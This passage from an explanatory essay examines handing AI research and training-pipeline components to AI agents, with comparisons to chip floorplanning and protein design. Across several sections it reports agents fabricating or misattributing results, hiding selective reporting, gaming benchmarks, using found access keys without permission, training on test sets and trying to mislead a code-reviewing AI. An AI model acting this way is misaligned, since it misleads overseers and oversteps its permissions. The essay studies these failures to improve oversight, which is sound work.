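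Wen and colleagues loosened the protocol because, during development, agents that had to follow a prescribed workflow (propose an idea, plan, write code, run a small test, train in full, analyse) did worse than agents with no workflow. The workflow forced agents to rush into full training with untested hypotheses, whereas agents without one first ran an experiment that needed little compute to see whether the hypothesis held. Giving the agents a list of specific ideas in advance also worked badly. Assigning each agent a different but vague direction worked best, because without one they soon converged on the same few approaches. Wen and colleagues saw the findings about workflows and idea lists across many development runs but did not check them at full scale.

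A workflow and a protocol constrain different things, so this doesn't show that fixed protocols are a mistake. A workflow dictates the order in which an agent thinks and works. The protocol for λ leaves the agent free to debug, run quick trials and organise the 60 runs as it likes, as long as the trials don't touch the final data or count towards the result. "Worse" also meant a lower PGR, a score the agents were able to game, so the freer agents may have done better partly because they gamed it more.

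The finding does show that a narrow question can miss better options. A sweep can establish which λ works best, but not whether a different kind of penalty would work better. To get some of the benefits of both open exploration and a fixed protocol, a team could let agents explore freely on the tuning data, freeze one candidate, and then test it under a fixed protocol. *The Agentic Scientist* gives an example protocol that works this way. The frozen candidate is retrained without anything saved from the search, and the final tests stay sealed until the candidate can no longer change.

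### Whether agents run and report experiments faithfully

A protocol only helps if the AI follows it and reports what happened. The least favorable evidence from 2026 is about agents that wrote whole papers, a much broader task than running a sweep.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested nine agents on follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions that the papers' own scientists had proposed. Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. One failed criterion was enough to fail a paper, and GPT-6 Astra was also the judge.

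In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-examined these papers. On a sample of 30, a second judge using another company's model passed twice as many papers as the first, but ranked the companies' agents in the same order. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Criteria designed to catch outright cheating, such as hard-coded results, almost never applied.

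In a sweep, misattributed numbers are both likely and serious. If an agent reports the rate for λ = 2 as the rate for λ = 3, a reviewer who searches the files for that number will still find it. In the labelled samples, a check that only looked for the value accepted between 87 and 95 percent of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also checks whether the surrounding text matches the source. People could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it certified to the right result, but it certified only about a quarter of all the numbers, and most of the rest were traceable too. As a simpler remedy, the researchers suggest that agents insert numbers directly from the result files instead of retyping them. The two people who did the tracing belonged to the research team, and all the papers came from one benchmark, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

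Agents also select results without properly reporting that they did so. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite Epoch AI's InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best for each data set, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts showed that they knew they were doing this. Once Epoch removed the selection that its rules didn't allow, little of the claimed improvement remained.

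Sometimes agents never run the planned experiments. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents write 117 computer science papers. In 24 percent of the papers, the agent departed from its plan, for example by never running an ablation it had specified. Half the papers had too little evidence, such as a single seed where the result depended on chance. The share of papers that contradicted the agent's own files or code was 5 percent for OpenAI's Codex, 31 percent for Claude Code and 77 percent for Kimi Code. These agents used models from early 2026 or before. The large differences between them suggest that a team should measure its own agent's record. Reading the papers alone would not have been enough to catch these problems. An automated reviewer that saw only the text scored Claude Code's papers about as highly as human submissions to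 a leading conference, and scores fell when reviewers could also see the code and logs.

Agents also misread their own results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined the logs of agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Of the results that the agents took to be improvements, only 16 percent really beat the run's previous best, but the agents built later experiments on 91 percent of them. In a chip-design task, the figures were 29 and 52 percent. An agent that keeps the best of many noisy results and builds on it repeats the selection error at every step.

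The evidence on narrower work is more encouraging, though still mixed. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), agents reran published analyses from the original data and code, with the names of the papers removed. Claude Code got 93.4 percent of the tasks right and Codex 62.1 percent. The agents could fully identify only 11 percent of the papers, so they probably weren't relying on remembered results. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent of those that involved launching them. These are OpenAI's internal estimates, and they don't measure how accurately the agents reported their failures.

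*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) shows the same contrast within one study. It gave agents six days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper, then had that paper's authors review the agents' work. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents handled the parts that people can specify in advance, including hundreds of experiments, but struggled to choose hypotheses and abandon dead ends. Both reviewers rejected the papers, and one wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", most of which a fixed protocol would prevent.

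A fixed protocol still needs enforcement. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks with no verified results. Instructions in its prompt didn't fix this, but checks built into the system did.

The team's original check was to rerun one value of λ picked at random. If the AI has misreported the result for only one of the twelve values, this check will miss it 11 times out of 12. The team could instead have the training system record every run in a log that the AI can't edit, and compute the averages from that log with a script that people wrote. If the log contains 90 runs when the protocol allowed 60, somebody should find out what the other 30 were for before reading the results.

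## Handing over one component of a training pipeline

In a sweep, the AI measures how different values of λ affect a reward rule that people wrote. The team could also ask the AI to write the rule. The AI would then be building part of the training process, and the team would judge the rule mainly by how the trained model behaves.

### The parts of the pipeline

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant that people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it answers prompts and gets a score for each answer. In the notation of *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), a model π receives a prompt x from a distribution μ, produces an answer y and earns a reward r(x, y). Training tries to maximise the expected reward,

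J(π) = E[r(x, y)], with x drawn from μ and y from π(x).

Reinforcement learning needs a starting model, a set of prompts, a reward rule and an update rule, which turns the rewards into changes to the model's weights. PPO and GRPO, two widely used update rules, make well-rewarded answers more likely while limiting how much the model changes at each step.

The parts of a training pipeline affect one another. In the controlled experiments of *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), the base model, the prompts and the reward function each affected how often training succeeded. A reward rule that passes its tests with one set of prompts may fail with another, so the team has to retest a new part whenever the parts around it change.

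In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave agents control of the training data and a few settings from a permitted list, but not the starting model, the training code or the scoring. Four agents worked on six benchmarks of coding, computer use, science and mathematics, with up to 16 hours and $500 of training for each combination. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the agent later beat its first valid attempt. But when an agent kept searching after its best result, its last attempt scored lower than that result 78 percent of the time. A team that hands over the data should therefore save every version and not assume that the last one is the best.

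Agents that control the whole pipeline have more ways to cheat than agents that control one component. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents ten hours on one GPU to improve a base model by any means. Some trained on the test set, some downloaded a finished model instead of training one, and some generated data without permission, using access keys they had found. An agent that can submit only data cannot submit a downloaded model, although it could still copy test questions into the data.

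### What the specification must contain

Suppose the team asks an AI to replace the reward rule, R = Q − λF. The team has to specify what the new rule receives and returns, what the AI may use to build it, what the rule should improve, what it must not damage, and who runs the tests.

| Item | What the team writes | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The question, the answer, the model's neutral answer and the quality rating Q | The rule uses the monitor's flags, which the team had ruled out |
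| Output | One number from 0 to 10 for each answer | Extreme rewards destabilise the update rule |
| Permitted means | Any program that calls no other AI model | The rule asks a stronger model for its opinion, and the team's model learns to please it |
| Target | Fewer false reports on question sets from three sources | The rule works on one kind of question only |
| Guards | Minimum answer quality, and a minimum share of harmless questions that get a direct answer | The model avoids false reports by becoming vague |
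| Tests | The team trains a model with the submitted rule and tells the AI only the total scores | The AI tunes the rule to the test questions |

The team lists the inputs it allows because a list of forbidden inputs would be easy to get around. If it banned only the flags, the AI could write a rule that recomputes them from the text of the answer. The permitted inputs still include that text, so people should read the rule and check whether any part of it imitates the monitor.

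### Ten alignment failures and their tests

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner handed over both the data and the training method to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to fix one alignment failure at a time in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The ten failures were sycophancy (caving to a user's beliefs), jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material the model reads), power seeking, deception (saying under pressure what the model knows to be false), hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Deception in this sense is almost exactly the failure in the running example.

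Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, sharing their findings and a leaderboard. They could use almost any training method, but each attempt got only about 30 minutes on one GPU. Before training, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, and it could not change the paper after seeing the result. Another instance of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model.

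The agents submitted a trained model to a separate evaluator, which returned only overall figures. Agents in the weak-to-strong study had worked out the correct answers from their scores, and this setup makes that much harder.

For each benchmark b, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

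A method that raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 0.75 of the gap to 1. The agents' score was the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its ordinary average is 0.6, but its geometric mean is zero. A method that closes 0.4 of the gap on all three has a geometric mean of 0.4, so it ranks higher. Chen and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it forces a method to improve every benchmark. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure.

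A method also had to pass a capability check on 300 general knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 tests of following instructions. It did not pass if the trained model's 95 percent confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's. With samples this small, scores usually had to drop by more than 11 to 13 percentage points for a method to be rejected. Chen and colleagues say that the check therefore rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged. The best methods lowered the instruction-following score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. If the methods did no harm and the results were independent, ten drops out of ten would happen about once in a thousand times. The results weren't independent, because they shared questions and some models, but a real loss still seems the most likely explanation.

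For each failure, one benchmark that the agents never saw tested the same mechanism in a different setting. The top method on each leaderboard beat the untrained model on this held-out benchmark for all ten failures, though any improvement counted as a win. Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose which of the leading methods to study further, so they needed a different test for the methods they chose.

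They used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another scores the tested model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both roles. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than untrained models on almost every type of failure and conversation length, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

A higher score on the benchmarks didn't always mean a better audit. In the Petri audit for deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the bottom of the leaderboard raised the score to 8.1. A method from the middle lowered it to 5.4 and the winner lowered it to 5.7, a difference within the margin of error. Prompt injection showed a similar pattern, with 8.7 for the untrained model, 2.5 for a middling method and 2.1 for the winner. Chen and colleagues audited only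 four methods for each of these two failures, so they don't claim that the benefit levels off.

### Experienced researchers and their ideas

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each could spend up to eight hours on an idea for a training method, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPUs, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

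Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw results and so couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the best of about 150 scored methods. The researchers may not have been the strongest in the field, since people at leading AI companies would have more time, resources and incentive to develop an idea.

On deception, six researchers' ideas closed 20 percent of the gap on average, compared with 82 percent for the agents' best method. But Anthropic reports that this method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal, so at least one of the researchers' ideas was strong. The best human and AI ideas both relied mainly on training the model to give its own honest answers under pressure. The agent added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other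 a false one. The model had to affirm the true statement and correct the false one, so it couldn't succeed by contradicting everything.

Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that each began from a researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas for preventing jailbreaks made the search more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. In the weak-to-strong study, by contrast, assigning each agent a different vague direction worked best.

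Human ideas still mattered, because every search began with a review of the published literature, and the agents relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same known technique. The experiment shows only that an extra idea from a person added little when the agents already had the literature and a score to improve.

### One benchmark is not enough

Chen and colleagues also studied what happens when people supply a weaker test. One team of agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark and closed 70.9 percent of the gap on it. The same method closed 2.0 percent of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third, widening the gap by 11.9 percent.

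They repeated this for jailbreaks with three teams, each optimising a different benchmark. All three made progress on their own benchmark, but their winning methods changed the scores on the other benchmarks by less than 0.03 on average. Some methods scored well simply by making the model refuse more. On one benchmark, the methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1 percent of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6 percent. In the worst case, the model complied with only 6 percent of harmless requests, although the rules required at least 58 percent.

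A benchmark can therefore measure the right failure and still lead agents to a method that doesn't fix it. Chen and colleagues recommend using as many benchmarks as possible, because people can't easily predict which ones will lead to a fix that carries over.

The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a lucky score. In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI that approved its code (a few attempts did more than one of these). Only one cheating attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and Chen and colleagues reported none of them as a winning method. They found the cheating by having Claude models read each agent's record, including its written reasoning, so the 2.4 percent covers only what those models recognised. Chen and colleagues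 also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

### Claude Sonnet 5 and the training data of Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues came much closer to handing over a single component. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The agent could create training data but not propose new training methods, so each attempt was fast and took little compute.

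The early version had already received some supervised training with alignment-related data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The agent worked on all ten failures together because fixing one can worsen another. Chen and colleagues rejected any attempt that significantly worsened one failure, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it more likely to notice that it was being tested.

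In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 data sets. The best one had about 2,400 examples built from simple templates and public data. Training on it closed 65 percent of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72 percent.

The two figures are less comparable than they look. In the main study, Petri was a separate test that the agents never optimised. Here the agent optimised its Petri score directly, and the 65 percent is its best score on the same audit. Anthropic presumably hadn't tuned the released model to this audit, and the model's training also had to prevent many failures that the audit doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues say the finding doesn't directly apply to overall alignment.

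The same caution applies to the small amount of data. Anthropic calls the winning solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. Chen and colleagues compare it with published training pipelines for open models, which used 100 to 1,000 times more data. Neither comparison accounts for how much more a model had to learn from those pipelines. Nobody has tested whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might well want to do.

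Handing over only the data can also leave the AI without the part it needs to change. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues limited the agents to ordinary supervised fine-tuning but let them write any training data. The best method closed 4.5 percent of the gap. When the agents could use only unchanged public data, the best method closed 6.0 percent. When they could also add a term that trains the model to match a frozen copy of itself, they reached 18.7 percent, and with no restrictions they reached 26.4 percent. Each figure comes from a single search on one small model, so the ranking of the two data-only versions means little. Still, a team that saw only the 4.5 percent result might conclude that sycophancy is hard to fix, when it had handed over the wrong component.

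### Reward functions and learning rules outside alignment

AI had built components of training systems before this. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a task description and the simulator's code, and asked it to write several candidate reward functions for a simulated robot. A fixed learning algorithm trained a robot with each function, and GPT-4 used the results to write better ones. The generated functions beat those written by human experts on 83 percent of 29 tasks. People still supplied a separate measure of success for each task, such as how fast the robot ran.

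In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Nature, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the update rule with a neural network. They trained this network while many agents played 57 Atari video games, adjusting it so that agents learning from it would earn more reward. The resulting rule beat existing ones on those games and outperformed several leading algorithms on games not used to discover it.

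Language models can write update rules too. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, had Gemini 3 Pro Preview modify GRPO, which they used to train a small model on mathematics problems. The training data, learning rate and other settings stayed fixed. The best of 63 new rules raised a weighted score over six mathematics tests from 47.8 to 52.5. About 3.3 points of the gain came from one 30-problem competition, on which the model solved 13 problems instead of 8. The same score guided the search, so part of the gain is probably luck.

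Results in these cases are much easier to check than in alignment, because the test is close to what people want. If the goal is a fast robot or a high game score, people can measure it directly, and a bad reward function or update rule wastes only computing time. Alignment benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use.

The finished components also differ in how well people can inspect them. GPT-4's reward functions and Gemini's update rules were code that an engineer could read. The rule in the Nature paper is a network of learned weights, so people can study what it does but can't check it line by line. A team that wants to keep design authority should require a readable component, even if it performs slightly worse.

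### What people decide when they supply the tests

In the study by Chen and colleagues, people chose the ten failures, defined each one as a specific behaviour and picked the benchmarks. For each benchmark, they read roughly 25 questions and 25 model responses to check that it measured what they intended. The agents chose nearly everything else about the training, though often from methods other researchers had published.

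People also set limits, and these can matter more than the choice of score. In another experiment, agents spent a week reducing ten failures in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring submission got 48.02 but was disqualified because it refused too many harmless requests. The winner got 21.61 and barely passed that check. With a looser limit on refusals, a very different model would have won. Another limit disqualified models that produced gibberish, since the AI judge found nothing harmful in it. The researchers had to anticipate this problem before the search began.

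Chen and colleagues consider this work comparatively safe because tests decide whether a fix succeeds, unlike in the hard-to-supervise research that Bowkis and colleagues warn about. In an earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" makes this decision. The latest version refers to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate because fallible people chose the benchmarks, and AI models wrote the audit conversations and graded many of the answers.

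A team can still reject a component, but only for faults that its tests or reviewers detect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Others might appear only when an agent works for days, so a method that trains for 30 minutes against fixed questions would never encounter them. Agents have nothing to optimise against in these cases.

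Anthropic concluded from its weak-to-strong study that designing evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck in alignment research. Chen and colleagues suggest handing over part of this work too, by training a model to predict which failures the next generation of AI will have and building a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a test for it. Either could help a team find problems it had missed. But an AI that chooses the failures and writes the tests would be deciding what counts as aligned, so people would need to check those choices at least as carefully as the trained model.

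## Chip floorplans and designed proteins as precedents

The fixes in the ten-failures study had to satisfy benchmarks and an AI auditor, which are both proxies for how a model behaves in use. Chip designers and protein engineers also use proxies, but they can check an AI's work against a stricter standard before anyone relies on it. In both fields, people set the architecture and AI optimises one part.

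### Arranging a chip

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or an arithmetic unit. Engineers describe each block with a netlist, which lists its components and their connections. A block may have hundreds of macros, which are large components such as memory units, and millions of tiny logic gates called standard cells. Floorplanning means deciding where these go on the silicon, and placing the macros is the hard part. Poor placement leads to long wires, which make a chip slower and waste power.

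Human designers can spend months on a floorplan, partly because commercial design software may take up to 72 hours to evaluate each attempt. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, a paper in *Nature*, describe an AI that Google later named AlphaChip. It places the macros on a grid one at a time, and a simple program then spreads out the standard cells in clusters. The AI receives one reward at the end:

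R = −wirelength − λ × congestion − γ × density,

where congestion estimates how crowded the wiring will be, density measures how tightly the components are packed, and the weights λ and γ are both 0.01. To estimate the length of a connection, the program draws the smallest rectangle around the points it joins and adds the width to the height. Points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 5) need a rectangle 3 wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 8.

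The proxy cost is the negative of this reward. It is a quick-to-compute substitute for the power use, speed and area that engineers care about. The AI learns from tens of thousands of attempts, so a computer must be able to score each one in milliseconds. People supply the netlist, the size of the block, the positions of its outside connections and the weights.

A layout with a low proxy cost still needs further evaluation before it can be used in a chip. Engineers freeze the macros in place, and commercial software places the standard cells and calculates timing, congestion, area and power. According to Mirhoseini and colleagues, a layout is unusable if its slowest signal arrives much more than 150 picoseconds late or if congestion exceeds 1 percent. Before manufacture, engineers must also add the power supply and clock wiring, route every connection, fix the remaining timing problems and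 check the result against the factory's design rules.

### Google's results

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested the AI on five blocks of the TPU, Google's chip for running AI. They claimed that in under six hours it produced floorplans "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics. The slowest signal was less late than in the human layout on all five blocks, but the total lateness across the block was worse on three of them, and the wiring was slightly longer on two. Which layout is better therefore depends partly on the metric.

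Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) report in *That Chip Has Sailed* that Google used 10 of the AI's layouts in one generation of its TPU chips, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after, plus seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* adds that the chipmaker MediaTek has extended the method for its own products. Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to win the TPU engineers' trust, even after the AI's layouts measured better than those of human experts. The engineers could refuse any layout, so they kept authority over the chip's design.

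### The dispute over AlphaChip

Critics mostly dispute whether AlphaChip is better than older methods. The main alternative is simulated annealing, a 1980s technique that starts with a layout and repeatedly moves and swaps components, sometimes accepting a worse layout to avoid getting stuck.

By 2022 a second group at Google had written a paper claiming that a well-built version of annealing beat the AI. Google didn't approve it for publication. Goldie and colleagues say an internal committee found that the paper's experiments didn't support its claims.

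Google released code for its method in January 2022, but not the TPU blocks. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested the code on other chip designs, after reverse-engineering two functions that Google had supplied only in compiled form. In their tests, human designers, a commercial tool and simulated annealing all did better than Google's AI. They also found that Google's code prepared the netlist using component positions from commercial software, a step the *Nature* paper hadn't described.

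In September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the paper warning readers that its performance claims were in question. A year later it removed the note and published an addendum by the Google team. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor who concluded that there was "little that actually needs correcting". Google also released a version of AlphaChip pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, but not the blocks.

In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Igor Markov (2024) argues that the addendum addressed none of the major concerns. He points out that the proxy cost doesn't measure timing, so improvements in timing may be luck. He also says the *Nature* paper compared the AI with a weak version of annealing and used RePlAce, an academic placement program, in a way its makers hadn't intended. He suggests that Google would use the layouts anyway because companies often adopt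 their own tools for parts of a chip that don't limit its speed, even if better tools exist.

Google replied the same month. Goldie and colleagues objected that Cheng and colleagues had skipped pre-training, in which the AI practises on other blocks, and so had removed the method's main advantage. They said Cheng's team had also used 26 programs to collect experience instead of 512, stopped the training early and tested on older manufacturing processes. Markov answered that Google had stated in its own instructions that pre-training wasn't necessary for reproducing the results. He also accused the *Nature* paper of cherry-picking and misreporting, which Goldie and colleagues deny. They say that he failed to disclose that he had co-written the unpublished Google study and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

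Cheng and colleagues then repeated their work with most of these objections in mind. Their peer-reviewed *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, accepted by a journal in December 2025, used Google's pre-trained version of AlphaChip, ten times as many collecting programs as before and twice the suggested length of training. It tested three designs in each of three manufacturing processes, including one at 7 nanometres. Annealing produced shorter wiring than AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases and a lower proxy cost in six, but AlphaChip had less total lateness in six. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases. On one design, AlphaChip needed about 21,500 processor-hours and annealing about 900, counting one graphics chip as ten ordinary processors.

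The update also weakened one of the criticisms, because leaving out the positions from commercial software made little difference to the finished layouts with the newer code.

### What the maker's benchmark could not settle

In the update, Cheng and colleagues tested how well the proxy cost predicts the final result. They ranked 30 layouts of one design, all with a fairly low proxy cost, by that cost and by the commercial software's results. The rank correlation was 0.40 for wirelength and 0.05 for the lateness of the slowest signal. Ignoring ties, a correlation of τ means that the layout with the lower proxy cost is also the better one in (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs. That is 70 percent of pairs for wirelength and about 53 percent for the slowest signal, where chance would give 50 percent.

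Goldie and colleagues reply that useful proxies are often weak, and give the example of language models, which learn by predicting the next word. The comparison also leaves out poor layouts, and a proxy that can't rank good layouts may still reject bad ones. But a team shouldn't accept a better proxy cost as evidence of better timing. Results also vary a great deal between runs. In nine runs of AlphaChip on one design, without pre-training, the total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds.

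Google has put 50 of AlphaChip's layouts into TPUs after its engineers' usual checks, which is strong evidence that they are good enough to manufacture. It is much less certain that AlphaChip is the best way to produce such layouts. Google chose the five blocks for its comparison with RePlAce, ran both methods, and kept the blocks private, so nobody outside could repeat the comparison with a better-tuned alternative. Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction by November 2025.

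Google has better evidence than the five blocks, though it is also private. In 2020, engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing which method had made them. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 times to 4 and another 15 times to 1, with ties on the remaining blocks. According to Goldie and colleagues, licences forbid them to publish a comparison that names the tools. The critics' tests aren't neutral either, since Cheng and Kahng helped to create RePlAce. The public designs used in those tests also may not resemble a TPU.

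Suppose an AI builds a new monitor for the truthful model and claims that it catches more false reports than the old one. The team could use the monitor if it passes the acceptance test, regardless of that claim. If the team wants to know whether the new monitor is better, somebody other than the AI should choose the test cases and spend as much effort tuning the old monitor as the AI spent on the new one.

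### A circuit rewrite that engineers had not specified

AI has also changed a circuit itself, which floorplanning does not do. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to code and automatic tests score them. People gave it a heavily optimised arithmetic circuit from the TPU and asked for a version that used less area and power, without specifying how to change it. The system removed some unnecessary bits. The TPU's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in a forthcoming chip.

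The gain was modest, because the software that later turns such code into a circuit had found the same saving on its own. The example is more useful for showing how easily engineers could accept an idea they hadn't thought of. The new circuit had to give the same outputs as the old one, so they could check it without asking why the AI had proposed it. The team can check a faster version of its training code the same way, but not a new reward rule, because the rule is meant to change what the model does.

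### Proteins designed to fit a target

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and many medicines work by attaching to a protein in the body. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target. People choose the target and can mark the places on its surface where the binder should attach.

RFdiffusion, a model from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, then starts from random noise and generates a protein backbone that fits against the marked places. ProteinMPNN proposes amino-acid sequences that should fold into that backbone. AlphaFold2 predicts the shape each sequence would take, and researchers discard those whose predicted shape doesn't match the design. The laboratory makes the remaining proteins and measures whether they bind.

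In *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (2023), Watson, Juergens and colleagues tested 95 designs for each of five targets, and 19 percent of the designs bound. The laboratory's previous method, based on physical modelling, had succeeded roughly a hundred times less often on the same targets.

Newer systems have done better on some targets. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates between 10 and 100 percent, depending on the target. BindCraft adjusts a sequence until AlphaFold2 confidently predicts that it will bind. A sequence produced this way might score well only because of AlphaFold2's errors, so BindCraft checks it again with a version of the model trained only on single proteins. Users can also let the program choose the attachment site, a decision that people made in the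 RFdiffusion experiments.

Antibodies are harder to design. The company Chai Discovery reported in *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* (2025) that 16 percent of its model's designs bound. It tested up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets and found at least one binder for half of the targets. If every design had the same 16 percent chance, all 20 would fail for only about 3 percent of targets (0.84^20 ≈ 0.03). Because the designs failed for half of the targets, success must depend heavily on the target, and the average is a poor guide to results on a new one. The three systems' percentages also can't be compared safely, because the studies used different targets and different thresholds for binding.

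As with AlphaChip, the people who built these systems reported the results. Other laboratories can check the figures by making and measuring the published proteins, but nobody outside Google can rerun AlphaChip's comparisons on the company's private chip blocks. A protein that binds its target must still pass tests in cells and animals, then trials in patients, before it becomes a medicine.

### The conditions and the truthful model

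Four conditions made delegation work in these fields. The truthful model meets them only in part.

| Condition | Chip floorplans | Protein binders | The truthful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stable interface | Netlist, block size and outside connections | The target and usually the binding site | Holds for what the monitor receives and returns, but not for what it must detect |
| A cheap proxy | Proxy cost, in milliseconds | AlphaFold2's prediction | False reports on the tuning questions, after a training run |
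| An independent test | Commercial software, then the finished chip | A binding measurement | A proof checker for the lemma, but nothing as strong for the whole model |
| Failures found before use | Late signals and crowded wiring | Designs that don't bind | Only the failures that somebody thought to test for |

The monitor always receives a question and an answer and returns a flag, so it looks like the easiest part to treat as a chip floorplan. But the model it watches changes with every round of training and may start giving false reports of a kind new to the monitor, whereas a target protein stays much the same while people design a binder for it.

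The team has a proxy that is easy to measure, and even a weak proxy can be useful, since Google produced usable layouts with one. Cheng and colleagues could calculate how weak the chip proxy was by comparing it with better measurements from commercial software. For alignment, Chen and colleagues could compare their benchmark scores with audits by an AI model, but those audits are another proxy. The team can't yet measure how well its false-report rate predicts a model's honesty in ordinary use.

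Compared with these precedents, alignment mainly lacks an independent test. A model may recognise a test and behave differently, which a protein can't do. The release test also depends on the team's definition of a false report, which is debatable.

Protein designers can tolerate a success rate of 19 percent because their test is good and a failed design costs little. As an invented example, suppose 19 of 100 candidate reward rules make models truthful, and the team's test passes all of those and 5 percent of the others. About 23 rules pass, and four of them are bad. If only one candidate in 100 is good, about six pass and five of those are bad. Asking an AI for hundreds of candidates helps only if the test rarely passes a bad one. A laboratory can run another kind of measurement on the proteins that pass, but a second set of questions for testing models may miss the same failures as the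 first.

The consequences of finding a flaw late also differ. A chip that fails after manufacture needs an expensive redesign, and a medicine that fails in an early trial has reached only a few people under medical supervision. A released model might mislead a great many users before anyone noticed the flaw. The precedents therefore support delegating parts that the team can test separately and replace, such as a proof, a faster program or a monitor for a fixed model. They give much less support for trusting a finished model on the grounds that all its parts passed their tests.

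## Putting the parts together

A finished model can be unsafe even if every part passed its test, because the parts affect one another once they are connected. A property is compositional if the whole has it whenever every part does. For example, never writing to the disk is compositional, because a program doesn't write to the disk if none of its modules do. Finishing within a second is not compositional, because a hundred quick modules that run one after another may take a minute.

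Safety often isn't compositional, so even if the team checks the data set, the reward rule and the monitor separately, it still needs to test the truthful model as a whole before releasing it. Computer security has an example of this that people can prove in a few lines.

### Two machines that leak only when connected

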